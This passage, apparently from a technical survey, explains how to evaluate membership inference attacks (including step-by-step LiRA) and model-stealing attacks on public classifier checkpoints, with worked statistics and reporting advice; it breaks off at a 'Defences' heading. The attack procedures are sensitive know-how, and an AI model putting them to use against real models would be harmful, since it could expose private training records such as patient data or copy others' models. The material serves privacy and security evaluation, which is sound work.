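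*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) describes a strict version of the procedure. The researchers fitted their method and chose all settings using two model families, then tested it on a third. They saved their predictions, along with file hashes, before looking at the third family's results.

### How pooling can reverse a correlation

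A tester may want to know whether accurate models are easier or harder to attack. In the following invented data, the answer depends on whether she analyses the groups separately.

| Group | Test accuracy | Attack success on the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 60%, 65%, 70% | 40%, 35%, 30% |
| Large networks | 80%, 85%, 90% | 60%, 55%, 50% |

Within each group, attack success is one point lower for every extra point of accuracy, a perfect negative correlation. If she pools the six models, the correlation is +0.71, because the large networks are both more accurate and easier to attack.

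She can estimate the two relationships separately:

attack success = a + b₁ × (accuracy − group average accuracy) + b₂ × group average accuracy

In this example b₁ is −1 and b₂ is +1. A developer who wants to know how vulnerability changes with accuracy among networks of one size needs b₁. The pooled figure would mislead that developer, though it can help guess the vulnerability of an unknown model if the target population has the same mix of groups. A relationship across groups does not guarantee one within them. *Computational Typology* (2025) makes this point about human languages, where two grammatical features were correlated across language families but the analysis could not show whether they were also correlated within them.

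The direction of the relationship may also differ between groups, as Zhang and colleagues found for accuracy and model stealing in SecurityNet's benchmark models and its less accurate security models. The equation above would then average two opposite slopes and might show no relationship. The tester can instead give each group its own slope. *DEPART* (2026), a study of why language models perform unequally across languages, gives each of seven models its own slope for how finely it splits a language's words. Estimating separate slopes requires several checkpoints of differing accuracy in each group, so a sample with one model per family is not enough.

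### Why random seeds are not enough

Many researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds and report the spread of the results. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers keep the architecture, the data and the rest of the recipe the same, so the spread shows how much the result depends on chance in training. Public checkpoints also differ in their architecture, data and training recipe.

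Suppose she uses ten seeds to train models of the same kind as family A in the earlier table. The attack succeeds on 40% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, so her 95% confidence interval is about 39.3% to 40.7%. This is a good estimate for that recipe, but the attack succeeded on 64% of attempts against one of the public checkpoints in the table.

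In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) finds no clear answer in the field to what a representative sample of language models would be. He treats different seeds of one architecture as the simplest population to start with. He compared when nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models developed components that attend to the previous word or word fragment. The timing was very similar across seeds, and these components tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps at all four sizes. That is good evidence about Pythia models, which all learned from the same data. Comparing seeds is a useful early test because a finding that varies from seed to seed is unlikely to hold more widely.

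Repeating training with different seeds also helps show whether a difference between two training recipes is larger than chance variation. A study with ten seeds for each of three architectures has 30 checkpoints, but still only three architectures to generalise from.

### What a study should report

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, offer a checklist for papers that do more than show that a model once behaved in a certain way. They ask that readers be able to obtain the identical system, and that the paper give enough information about the model to support its claims. For public checkpoints, that means at least a link and a download date. They also recommend keeping a copy of the weights where the licence allows it.

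A study of an attack or defence on public checkpoints should report:

- the claim, the target population and how much each model counts;
- the sampling frame and its date, the selection rule, and which models the researchers dropped and why;
- the exact version of each checkpoint, with a link, download date and file hash, its quantization, and the software and hardware used to run it;
- the family of each checkpoint and how the researchers assigned it;
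- which models they used to develop or tune the method, including relatives of those tested;
- the result for every checkpoint, including those on which the method failed;
- the number of families, and whether each interval describes the average or the next checkpoint;
- the results for each family left out of development, or a statement that nobody ran this test.

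## Testing membership inference on public checkpoints

Simple membership inference attacks need little more than the target model's outputs, so they can be run on almost any public checkpoint. The most accurate attacks depend on training dozens or hundreds of shadow models in much the same way as the target, which a tester can rarely do when someone else trained the target.

### Three kinds of attack

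A threshold attack applies one rule to every record. The simplest rule is to call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. The true positive rate is then the training accuracy and the false positive rate is the test accuracy, so the AUC follows directly from the overfitting gap:

AUC = 0.5 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

For ResNet-1202, the public CIFAR-100 model described earlier, this gives 0.5 + 0.214/2, or about 0.61. The attack would also flag 78.5% of non-members, so nobody could use it to identify a particular member.

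Other threshold attacks use the model's confidence. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, list several such scores, including entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. A model that is 99% sure of the wrong class has the same low entropy as one that is 99% sure of the right class. Modified entropy separates the two cases by taking the correct label into account. If the model gives the correct class y a probability of p_y and each wrong class i a probability of p_i:

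modified entropy = −(1 − p_y)·log p_y − the sum over all wrong classes of p_i·log(1 − p_i)

With two classes, the result is close to 0 when the model assigns 99% probability to the right answer and about 9 when it assigns 99% to the wrong one. Training examples tend to have low values.

Shokri and colleagues' attack trains a classifier on the outputs of several shadow models to separate members from non-members. A later version, ML-Leaks, uses one shadow model and only the three highest probabilities in each output (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*).

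The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allows for the fact that some records are easier than others. A model may be confident about a clear photograph of a horse whether or not it learned from that photograph. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how the attack works:

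1. Train many shadow models on random halves of the data, so that about half of the models have seen any given record.
2. Ask each shadow model for p, its confidence in the record's correct class, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Query the target model with the record and convert its confidence in the same way.
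5. Divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, call the record a member.

Suppose the target is 99.6% confident about each of two photographs, so a threshold on confidence would treat them alike. Both have a converted score of about 5.5, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. One photograph is blurred, and its curves are centred on 6 for models that saw it and 3 for models that did not. The ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. The other photograph is clear, and its curves are centred on 6 and 5.8. The ratio is 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way.

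An "offline" version of LiRA needs less compute because it uses only shadow models that were not trained on the record. It measures how unusual the target model's score would be for a non-member.

### What is missing when the target is already trained

A researcher who trains the target model can choose at random which records go into the training set, so that members and non-members differ only by chance, except that the model was trained on the members. With a public checkpoint, the publisher has already chosen the training records, and the tester usually has to use the standard test set as non-members. This works well if the makers of the data set split it at random. However, the publisher may have trained several versions and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The model would then perform slightly better on the test images than on new ones, and the attack would look slightly weaker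 than it is.

The list of training records may also be wrong. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a fifth of the supposed members were never in the training set, which is possible for ResNet-1202, the measured true positive rate falls to about 8% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1%). If just 1% of the supposed non-members were in the training set, the measured false positive rate doubles to about 0.2% (0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%). At low false positive rates, a small error in the list of non-members can therefore distort the results more than a large error in the list of members.

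Shadow models cause further difficulties. Bai and colleagues list what the attacker must know for each attack. The table applies their list to public checkpoints.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the target's outputs | Difficulty with a public checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Data like the training data | Finding comparable non-members |
| Classifier-based, with shadow models | The same, plus the architecture and training settings | Publishers often leave out the recipe, and no part of the training data is unused |
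| LiRA | The same, for many shadow models | The same, plus the cost of training them |
| Inverse Hessian attack, which analyses the weights | The weights, and every training record except the one in question | The publisher must have disclosed all the training data |

If the training data is public, a tester can train shadow models on random halves of it, but each will learn from only half as many records as the target did. The tester may also get the training recipe wrong. Rahmani and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose training images they altered at random with a standard set of distortions. Training the shadow models in the same way made LiRA up to five times as successful. But when they combined several kinds of alteration in the target's training, shadow models trained without these alterations worked better. They suspect that so much randomness is hard to imitate and hides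 which images are difficult. A tester who doesn't know the recipe therefore can't assume that a closer imitation would have produced a stronger attack.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who already holds part of the real training set and so needs no shadow models. This attacker queries the target with the known members and with test images, then trains the classifier on the target's outputs. A hospital that contributed patient records to a shared model would be in this position if it wanted to find out which patients other hospitals had contributed. Most outsiders would not have any of the training data, and Jebreel and Sánchez consider it unrealistic for an attacker to calibrate an attack on it.

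### Results on SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues ran two threshold attacks, based on correctness and modified entropy, and one classifier-based attack. The modified entropy attack was only slightly better than guessing on the benchmark models for two of the most popular data sets in security research, but it did well on bird species classifiers.

| Data set | Training images per class | AUC of the modified entropy attack |
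|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | About 7,300 | About 0.565 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | About 0.565 |
| ImageNet-1k | About 1,300 | Generally below 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | Clearly higher than on SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | About 30 | Above 0.8 on almost all models |

Many earlier papers reported attacks that did far better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their benchmark models' higher accuracy and smaller overfitting gaps. They were surprised that the attack did poorly on ImageNet-1k, where the gaps are wider, and suspect that its large and varied training set makes members harder to identify. The order of the data sets in the table supports this, although the data sets also differ in subject and number of classes.

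Within a data set, models with wider overfitting gaps were only slightly easier to attack. The correlation between gap and attack AUC was 0.204 for CIFAR-10 and 0.247 for ImageNet-1k, so the gap accounted for only about 4% and 6% of the variation in AUC. The CIFAR-10 correlation may be weak partly because the benchmark models for that data set all have fairly small gaps. A tester who groups public checkpoints by overfitting gap should therefore also group them by data set, or at least by the number of training images per class.

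The success of the correctness-based attack closely followed the gap on every data set except SVHN, where the gaps were too small for a stable result. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that it transfers better to unknown models. But the formula given earlier guarantees this pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that the attack will find many members in an unknown model. In these tests, the attack generally did worse than the other two.

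The classifier-based attack was mostly no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It also did poorly on ImageNet-1k when it received all 1,000 probabilities for each image. With only the top three, its AUC rose by 5.1% on average and roughly matched that of the modified entropy attack. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100 and the bird images, which have fewer classes. ML-Leaks had found that the attack performed equally well with the top three probabilities and with all of them, which would have misled anyone who then attacked an ImageNet model with the full output.

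On CIFAR-10, the security models formed two clusters. The more accurate cluster was about as vulnerable to the modified entropy attack as the benchmark models. The less accurate models appeared less vulnerable, even with similar overfitting gaps. Testing only poorly trained models could therefore underestimate the risk, while testing badly overfitted ones is likely to overestimate it.

Adversarial training could explain the low accuracy of the second cluster, but the pattern can arise without it. Rahmani and colleagues ran LiRA on more than 1,000 models they had trained themselves, all with the same architecture and training images. Among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones again tended to be more vulnerable. The gap still predicted the attack's success much better than test accuracy did. Success varied up to 10-fold among models with the same gap and up to 100-fold among models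 with the same test accuracy.

SecurityNet's low scores for CIFAR-10 don't show that public CIFAR-10 models are safe, because Zhang and colleagues did not run LiRA. Jebreel and Sánchez compared LiRA with an attack that uses a single threshold for all records, running both on the same CIFAR-10 models. The single-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.60. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found about 0.1% of members, the same as guessing, while LiRA found 10.3%.

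### LiRA on better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez tested how well LiRA works on models trained with more care than those in the original paper. For each data set and training method, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data. They used each model in turn as the target, with the other 255 as its shadow models.

They used three training methods. The baseline copied the method in the original LiRA paper. The second added standard techniques against overfitting, such as altering the training images in more varied ways and randomly switching off some neurons. The third also used transfer learning, fine-tuning a model already trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

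| Training method | Test accuracy | Standard LiRA | LiRA with a shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 10.27% | 9.14% |
| Techniques against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.72% | 3.48% |
| The same, plus transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.52% | 0.83% |

Standard LiRA's success fell by a factor of about 20 from the first row to the last, while test accuracy rose. The variant in the last column, which assumes the same spread of scores for every record, did better on the well-trained models. If an attacker always picked the better version, success would fall by a factor of only about 12.

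The results on other data sets were similar. On CIFAR-100, standard LiRA found 15.8% of members with the baseline, 3.1% with the techniques against overfitting and 2.4% with transfer learning. On a traffic sign data set, where even the baseline models were 98.7% accurate, it found only 0.27% with the baseline and 0.11% with transfer learning, close to guessing.

The fall in the true positive rate also makes each accusation less reliable. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records, of which 10% were in the training set, and sets the false positive rate at 0.1%. On a baseline CIFAR-10 model, standard LiRA flags about 103 of the 1,000 members and 9 of the 9,000 non-members:

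precision = 0.1 × 10.27% / (0.1 × 10.27% + 0.9 × 0.1%) ≈ 92%

With transfer learning, it flags about 5 members and the same 9 non-members:

precision = 0.1 × 0.52% / (0.1 × 0.52% + 0.9 × 0.1%) ≈ 37%

Most of the records flagged in the second case were never in the training set. The shared-variance variant does somewhat better, with a precision of about 48%. Other attacks also lose precision at this base rate. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues found that only 16 of 61 attack and data set pairs had a demonstrated precision of at least 95% when 10% of the records were members. For some of the others, the original papers did not report enough to tell.

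### Setting the threshold

These calculations assume that the attacker achieves a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%. Most earlier studies set the threshold using the target's own scores and the true list of members, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead calculated the right threshold for each of the 255 shadow models and applied the median to the target. At 0.1%, this hardly changed the two precision figures, which became 91.9% and 37.3%.

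At a false positive rate of 0.001%, whether the threshold was set on the target or taken from the shadow models made a large difference for the well-trained models. Each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate corresponds to a quarter of a record. A threshold set on the target therefore allowed no false positives, and precision was 100% by construction. With thresholds from the shadow models and 10% members, standard LiRA's precision was 99.5% for baseline models, 90.9% with the techniques against overfitting and 70.8% with transfer learning. The results also varied widely between targets.

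An outsider may have a realistic way to set a threshold without shadow models, although Jebreel and Sánchez call thresholds from shadow models the only realistic option. Someone attacking a public checkpoint can photograph new objects after its release and use those pictures as known non-members, provided they resemble the training images closely enough. The precision of the threshold then depends on the number of pictures. With 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to ten pictures above the threshold, but a rate of 0.001% is too small to measure.

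### Do repeated attacks find the same records?

Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds, and compared the records that LiRA flagged at a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%. For any two runs, about half of the records flagged in either were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 records at least once but only 367 of them, or 7.6%, every time. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the share flagged every time was 15.2%.

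The ranking of records from most to least vulnerable was more stable. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked records. The researchers therefore recommend using LiRA to rank records by vulnerability rather than to pick out a small, definite set from one run.

A public checkpoint's weights are fixed, but in this experiment the researchers retrained the targets along with the shadow models. The figures therefore don't show how well two attacks on the same weights would agree. A tester could measure that agreement by training a second set of shadow models and attacking the same checkpoint again. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves warn that disagreement between training runs does not mean a deployed model is safe.

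### How closely these targets resemble public checkpoints

The target models in the LiRA re-evaluation were also trained for the study, using half of the available data, and the shadow models shared their architecture and settings. The experiment shows what careful training can achieve, but a public checkpoint benefits only if its publisher trained it similarly.

Some publishers apparently did not use techniques against overfitting. ResNet-1202 has an overfitting gap of 21.4 points on CIFAR-100. The re-evaluation's baseline models for that data set had a gap of 27.5 points, which fell to 11.5 with techniques against overfitting and 9.2 with transfer learning. ResNet-1202 is closer to the baseline, which Jebreel and Sánchez criticise as unrealistic, than to their well-trained models. If the gap is a good guide, LiRA could do considerably better on this public model than on those well-trained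 ones.

The ratio of test loss to training loss may be a better guide. Baseline CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy gap of only 6.3 points, but their average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images. They classified both kinds of image well, but with much higher confidence on the training images. The techniques against overfitting reduced the ratio to 1.9. Across 41 combinations of data set, architecture and training method, LiRA found more members in models with higher ratios and did much worse on those with ratios below 2.

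Anyone with a public checkpoint and its training data can calculate this ratio in a few minutes without training shadow models. It can't replace the attack, since a model that has learned very little will also have a low ratio. But a tester could use it to sort hundreds of checkpoints into groups by ratio and run LiRA on a few from each. Running LiRA on all of them would take too long. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train 256 small CIFAR-10 models, at seven minutes each.

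### Fine-tuned models with few examples

Many public checkpoints are fine-tuned versions of other models. They may resist membership inference as well as the transfer learning models above, but the results of Bai and colleagues suggest that this depends on how many examples the developer had. They took an image model pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, trained a new final layer on CIFAR-100 and varied the number of images per class. The table shows the median share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

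| Images per class | LiRA with 64 shadow models | Threshold based on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 3% |
| 16 | 54% | 1% |
| 32 | 39% | Less than 1% |
| 64 | 30% | Less than 1% |
| 128 | 21% | Less than 1% |
| 256 | 11% | Less than 1% |

The results for very small training sets are imprecise. With eight images per class, the middle half of LiRA's ten results spanned 20 percentage points. Even so, LiRA's success clearly falls as the training set grows, and with 2,048 images per class on CIFAR-10, it found only about 2% of members.

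This matters for models in medicine and other fields with little data, where developers often fine-tune because they can't train from scratch. A clinic with 30 scans of each condition could publish an accurate classifier that exposes many of its patients. The threshold attack would detect almost none of this exposure at such a low false positive rate.

Shadow models may also be easier to train for fine-tuned checkpoints. If the model card names the base model, the attacker can download it and train only a new final layer, which takes much less compute than repeating the original training. Bai and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 64 shadow models. The strongest attacks also worked about equally well whether the developer had trained only the final layer or the whole network. The attacker still has to guess the training settings and find suitable data.

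On a set of medical tissue images with 65,536 images per class, LiRA was no better than guessing. The inverse Hessian attack found about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The results varied a great deal between repeats. The inverse Hessian attack requires the weights and all the other training records, so few outsiders could use it, but an auditor could if the publisher had released both.

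### Average success and exposed individuals

Jebreel and his colleagues conclude in both critical papers that membership inference is a weaker threat than the literature suggests. One reply is that a low average can hide serious exposure for a few people. Each CIFAR-10 target model in the LiRA re-evaluation was trained on about 25,000 images. If these had been patient records, the 0.52% that LiRA still found after transfer learning would have been about 130 patients. Jebreel and his colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found vulnerable records even in models that were not overfitted.

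The attacker may also know more than the 10% base rate implies. If all the candidates were patients at the clinic that trained the model, perhaps half of them are in the training set. The same attack would then have a precision of about 84% instead of 37%. The right base rate depends on what the attacker already knows, so a study should report precision at several base rates.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that an attacker can be certain of a person's attributes only when the training set covers the whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. Otherwise, someone outside the training set might match what the attacker knows, so the person can plausibly deny being a member. This is a reasonable objection to claims that membership inference reveals salaries or other attributes. It is less convincing for their own example of an addiction treatment programme, where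 being in the data is itself the secret and a strong suspicion can do harm.

A developer auditing a model before release has good reason to assume a strong attacker. Once she publishes the weights, she can't recall the copies others have downloaded, and someone may later attack them with better methods or more information. She also has the true list of members and can use it to set thresholds on the model itself. The result measures how much a well-informed attacker could find out with that method. She would be wrong to report it as a typical outsider's success rate, which is better estimated using thresholds from other data and a realistic base rate.

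A model can leak more than even a strong audit detects. Jebreel and Sánchez describe LiRA as a way to estimate an upper bound on leakage, which makes sense for attackers with weaker methods. But Bai and colleagues found cases where LiRA failed and a different attack with more information succeeded. If LiRA finds 0.5% of members, at least some records are exposed, and a better attack might find more.

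### Language models with published training data

For most language models, testers can't tell which texts were in the training data. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions, because their developers published the data along with the weights. Testers can look up a passage and be fairly sure whether the model was trained on it. They still need comparable passages that were not in the data, preferably ones the developers set aside at random before training.

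Without such a set, an evaluator who uses texts written after the training data ends as non-members can overestimate how well an attack works. Suppose the members are news articles from before 2020 and the non-members are articles from 2023. The later articles mention new people, products and events, which are harder for the model to predict. An attack that treats predictable text as a sign of membership will then separate the two groups well, even if the model has not memorised a single article, because it is detecting the date, just as the attack in the photography example detected the camera. Jebreel and Sánchez list differences in time among the conditions that can give attackers an advantage.

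A tester can check whether members and non-members differ as texts by training a simple classifier on the texts alone. If the classifier can tell them apart, the attack's score may reflect those differences rather than memorisation by the language model. Matching the articles by date, source and topic reduces this problem. Copied text causes another, because a "non-member" article may quote several paragraphs from a member. A yes-or-no label then doesn't describe how much of the article was in the training data.

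Jebreel and colleagues cite two studies in which membership inference barely beat guessing on large models trained on large, broad data sets. This resembles the weak results for ImageNet classifiers, and any single record plausibly matters less in a huge training set. The finding may not hold for language models fine-tuned on a few hundred private documents. Bai and colleagues report that Meeus and colleagues recommend using fine-tuned language models to study memorisation. A tester who does the fine-tuning can again choose the members at random, but she is then testing a model she trained herself.

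## Testing model stealing on public checkpoints

Model stealing is easier to test on a public checkpoint than membership inference, because the tester can score the attack without knowing the checkpoint's training records. But the result depends heavily on the surrogate she trains, and a poor surrogate can make any target look safe.

### The attack step by step

1. Choose the query images. They may come from the target's own training set, from a similar or unrelated collection, or from an image generator.
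2. Send each image to the target and record the answer, which is either a label (the winning class) or a probability for every class.
3. Choose an architecture and starting weights for the surrogate. The weights can be random, which researchers call training from scratch, or come from a public checkpoint.
4. Train the surrogate to reproduce the recorded answers.
5. Measure its accuracy, and its agreement with the target, on images that neither model has trained on.

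The target's probabilities give the surrogate more information than labels alone. If the target assigns a photograph probabilities of 70% cat, 25% lynx and 5% fox, they also indicate that this cat looks rather like a lynx.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) puts the usual price of a query in 2023 at around $0.001, so 25,000 answers would cost about $25. Finding suitable images can be harder than paying for the queries.

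### Results for 389 public classifiers

Zhang and colleagues attacked 389 benchmark models from SecurityNet. In the main experiment, the attacker had half of the target's training images and received all of the target's output probabilities. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with one set of training settings. The third column is the surrogates' average accuracy divided by the targets'. The last column is the correlation between target and surrogate accuracy.

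| Data set | Query images | Surrogate accuracy ÷ target accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | About 37,000 | 0.953 | −0.603 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 0.796 | −0.693 |
| ImageNet-1k | About 640,000 | 0.496 | −0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | Not reported | −0.873 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | About 3,000 | Well below ImageNet-1k | Not reported |

On ImageNet-1k, the targets averaged 73.1% accuracy and the surrogates 36.3%. The attack did worst against strong targets. On most ImageNet-1k models with more than 75% accuracy, the surrogate stayed below 40%. On RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million parameters, it reached only 25.6%.

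Jagielski and colleagues had already found that more accurate targets were harder to steal, but they tested far fewer models. The size of the effect differs between data sets. The correlation is fairly strong on CIFAR-10, but nearly all the surrogates scored between about 74% and 79%, so the choice of target made a difference of five points at most.

### The reversed correlation

For SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 security models, the correlation between target and surrogate accuracy was −0.362 in the more accurate cluster, negative as it was for benchmark models, but +0.998 in the less accurate cluster. Zhang and colleagues also infer a positive correlation in an earlier study of stealing, where the attack did worse on targets with wider overfitting gaps. All the targets in that study had 100% training accuracy, so a wider gap meant lower test accuracy.

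A researcher who tested only weak targets could draw the wrong conclusion about strong ones. Suppose her three targets have accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75%, and her surrogates reach 62%, 67% and 72%. She would extrapolate to a surrogate accuracy of 92% for a target with 95% accuracy, but the SecurityNet surrogates for targets in that range reached less than 80%. She would also conclude that the most accurate models are the most vulnerable to this attack, although they were the hardest to copy in SecurityNet.

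One plausible reason for the reversal is that different factors limit the surrogate in each group. A surrogate learns the mistakes of a target that is often wrong, so a more accurate target produces a better surrogate. Once the target is right more than 92% of the time, its mistakes matter less, and the surrogate's own training may become the main limit.

That would explain why the surrogates stop improving but not why they get worse. The targets' confidence might explain the decline. ResNet-1202, the public CIFAR-100 model described earlier, classifies 99.95% of its training images correctly. If it is also nearly certain about them, an attacker who queries it with those images learns little more than the labels that came with the data set. Less accurate targets may make less confident predictions, which give the attacker more information. A tester could check this by repeating the attack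 with labels only, which removes any advantage from less confident predictions.

### Unrelated images and larger surrogates

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) gave a much more alarming picture of model stealing. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the target's training data nor what its classes mean. The four targets they trained recognised general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of a diabetic eye disease. They queried these targets with images from large unrelated collections, and surrogates trained on the responses reached between 81% and 96% of their targets' accuracy. For the bird classifier, a surrogate trained using random ImageNet pictures reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with the target's 76.5%, although only about 1% of the bird classes were also ImageNet classes.

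Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack with about 100,000 unrelated images from ImageNet, and with the larger WRN-50 as the surrogate instead of ResNet-18. Both changes made the attack less effective. The table shows the average fall in surrogate accuracy. These figures seem to be percentages of the accuracy in the main experiment, not percentage points, because a fall of over 40 points would have left accuracy on CIFAR-100 close to zero.

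| Data set | Unrelated query images | Larger surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 21.4% | Not reported |

The result for larger surrogates contradicts *Knockoff Nets*, which found that they helped. However, a larger network usually needs more data or longer training before its extra capacity is useful. Oliynyk and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34 as surrogates for three CIFAR-10 targets. ResNet-18 was more accurate every time with 1,000 queries, and ResNet-34 was with 45,000. They recommend matching the surrogate to the query data, not to the size of the target. WRN-50 did only slightly worse than ResNet-18 on SVHN, the easiest of the three data sets, but far worse on CIFAR-100, as one would expect if it had been undertrained.

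### A hard target or a weak attacker

The two studies also differ in how they initialised the surrogate. Orekondy and colleagues started theirs from weights already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognise shapes and textures before the first query. Zhang and colleagues apparently started from scratch, and they attribute their lower accuracy on birds to this difference. Their surrogate had to learn to recognise even shapes and textures from about 3,000 query images of 200 species, or roughly 15 per species.

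Attackers can download pretrained weights instead of training from scratch, so a target may be easy to steal even if an attack without those weights fails.

Oliynyk and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models that returned only labels. These targets had accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1%, about the same range as SecurityNet's benchmark models. With 20,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate pretrained on ImageNet reached 93% to 94%. With 1,000 queries it reached 82%, more than the SecurityNet surrogates achieved with 25,000 queries and full probabilities. Pretraining accounts for only part of the difference, since a small network trained from scratch reached 85% with 20,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also tuned the settings at every step of their attack, which probably helped.

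How the results vary across targets also depends on the attacker. The next table gives the accuracy of surrogates trained on 45,000 outputs from the target model. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but different, harder images. The generated images come from Stable Diffusion.

| Surrogate and query images | Target with 91.8% accuracy | Target with 93.6% | Target with 97.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
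| Pretrained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 87.6% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, generated | 78.9% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| SimpleNet from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| SimpleNet from scratch, CINIC-10 | 84.7% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| SimpleNet from scratch, generated | 67.1% | 67.6% | 51.0% |

On CINIC-10 images, the pretrained surrogate did better against more accurate targets, while the one trained from scratch did worse. Both surrogates had the same targets and queries, so whether higher target accuracy helped or hurt depended on the surrogate. With generated images, both did worst against the most accurate target. SecurityNet's negative correlations could therefore partly reflect Zhang and colleagues' choice of surrogate.

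Agreement can likewise rise with the target's accuracy. If T is the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the surrogate copies and m the share of its mistakes that the surrogate copies, then:

agreement = T × c + (1 − T) × m

In one case, the target had 93.6% accuracy, and a pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate copied 98.4% of its correct answers and 21.1% of its mistakes. The surrogate therefore agreed with the target on 0.936 × 98.4% + 0.064 × 21.1%, or about 93.5%, of inputs. Correct answers are much easier to copy than mistakes, so a target that makes fewer mistakes is easier to imitate, provided the surrogate is good enough to learn the correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that strong attackers get higher agreement from better targets.

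Their evidence comes from only three targets, all of which they trained themselves on one data set. SecurityNet was meant to fix this weakness. Their most accurate target was also the only pretrained one. They suspect that a surrogate copies a target better when both started the same way, so the pretrained surrogate may have benefited from that match as well as from the target's accuracy. SecurityNet covers hundreds of targets but only a few versions of one attack, and more targets would not make up for that. Its results are good evidence that this attack makes poor copies of accurate ImageNet classifiers, but they only weakly support the broader claim that such classifiers are hard to steal.

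Pretrained surrogates can also make an attack look better than it is. In *Knockoff Nets*, the target and surrogate were both ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the method, again building the surrogates from public pretrained models. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack performed well provided both models were pretrained. Many public checkpoints are fine-tuned from popular base models, so an attacker may often be able to meet that condition. But a test that always meets it would overstate the risk to models trained from scratch.

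### An experiment that would decide

A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by attacking the same public checkpoints with surrogates of different strength. She could select 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers from SecurityNet, all from different families and with a wide range of accuracy, and send them the same 25,000 images.

| Surrogate | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with the original SecurityNet settings | Whether she can reproduce the negative correlation |
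| ResNet-18 from scratch, tuned and trained until it stops improving | Whether short or poorly tuned training caused it |
| ResNet-18 from public pretrained weights, also tuned | Whether it persists against a realistic attacker |
| The same pretrained ResNet-18, trained on the true labels | How well the attacker could do without the target |

If the pretrained surrogate also does worse against more accurate targets, something about those targets makes them harder to steal. If its accuracy stays level or rises, the negative correlation came from the weak attacker. She would run each attack once with the targets' output probabilities and once with only their labels, to see whether the targets' confidence affects the results.

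Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a surrogate trained on true labels. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest this comparison as a way to check whether an architecture suits the task. It also shows how much the attacker gained from the target. Several of their pretrained surrogates were more accurate than the models they copied, so some of that accuracy must have come from elsewhere. If a surrogate reaches 95% with the target's answers and 95% with the true labels, using the target has saved the attacker from labelling the data but has not made the surrogate more accurate than true labels would.

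The tester should also measure how often the surrogate trained on true labels agrees with each target, and count only agreement above that level as evidence of copying. Two models with accuracies of 97.1% and 96.5% must both be right on at least 93.6% of images, even if neither has learned from the other. They may share some mistakes too, because some photographs are hard for every model.

For ImageNet targets, the tester needs a surrogate pretrained on other images, because one pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures would already have learned the task. Testing on CIFAR-10 alone would not be enough, because ImageNet is where the SecurityNet attack failed most clearly on strong targets.

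### Defences

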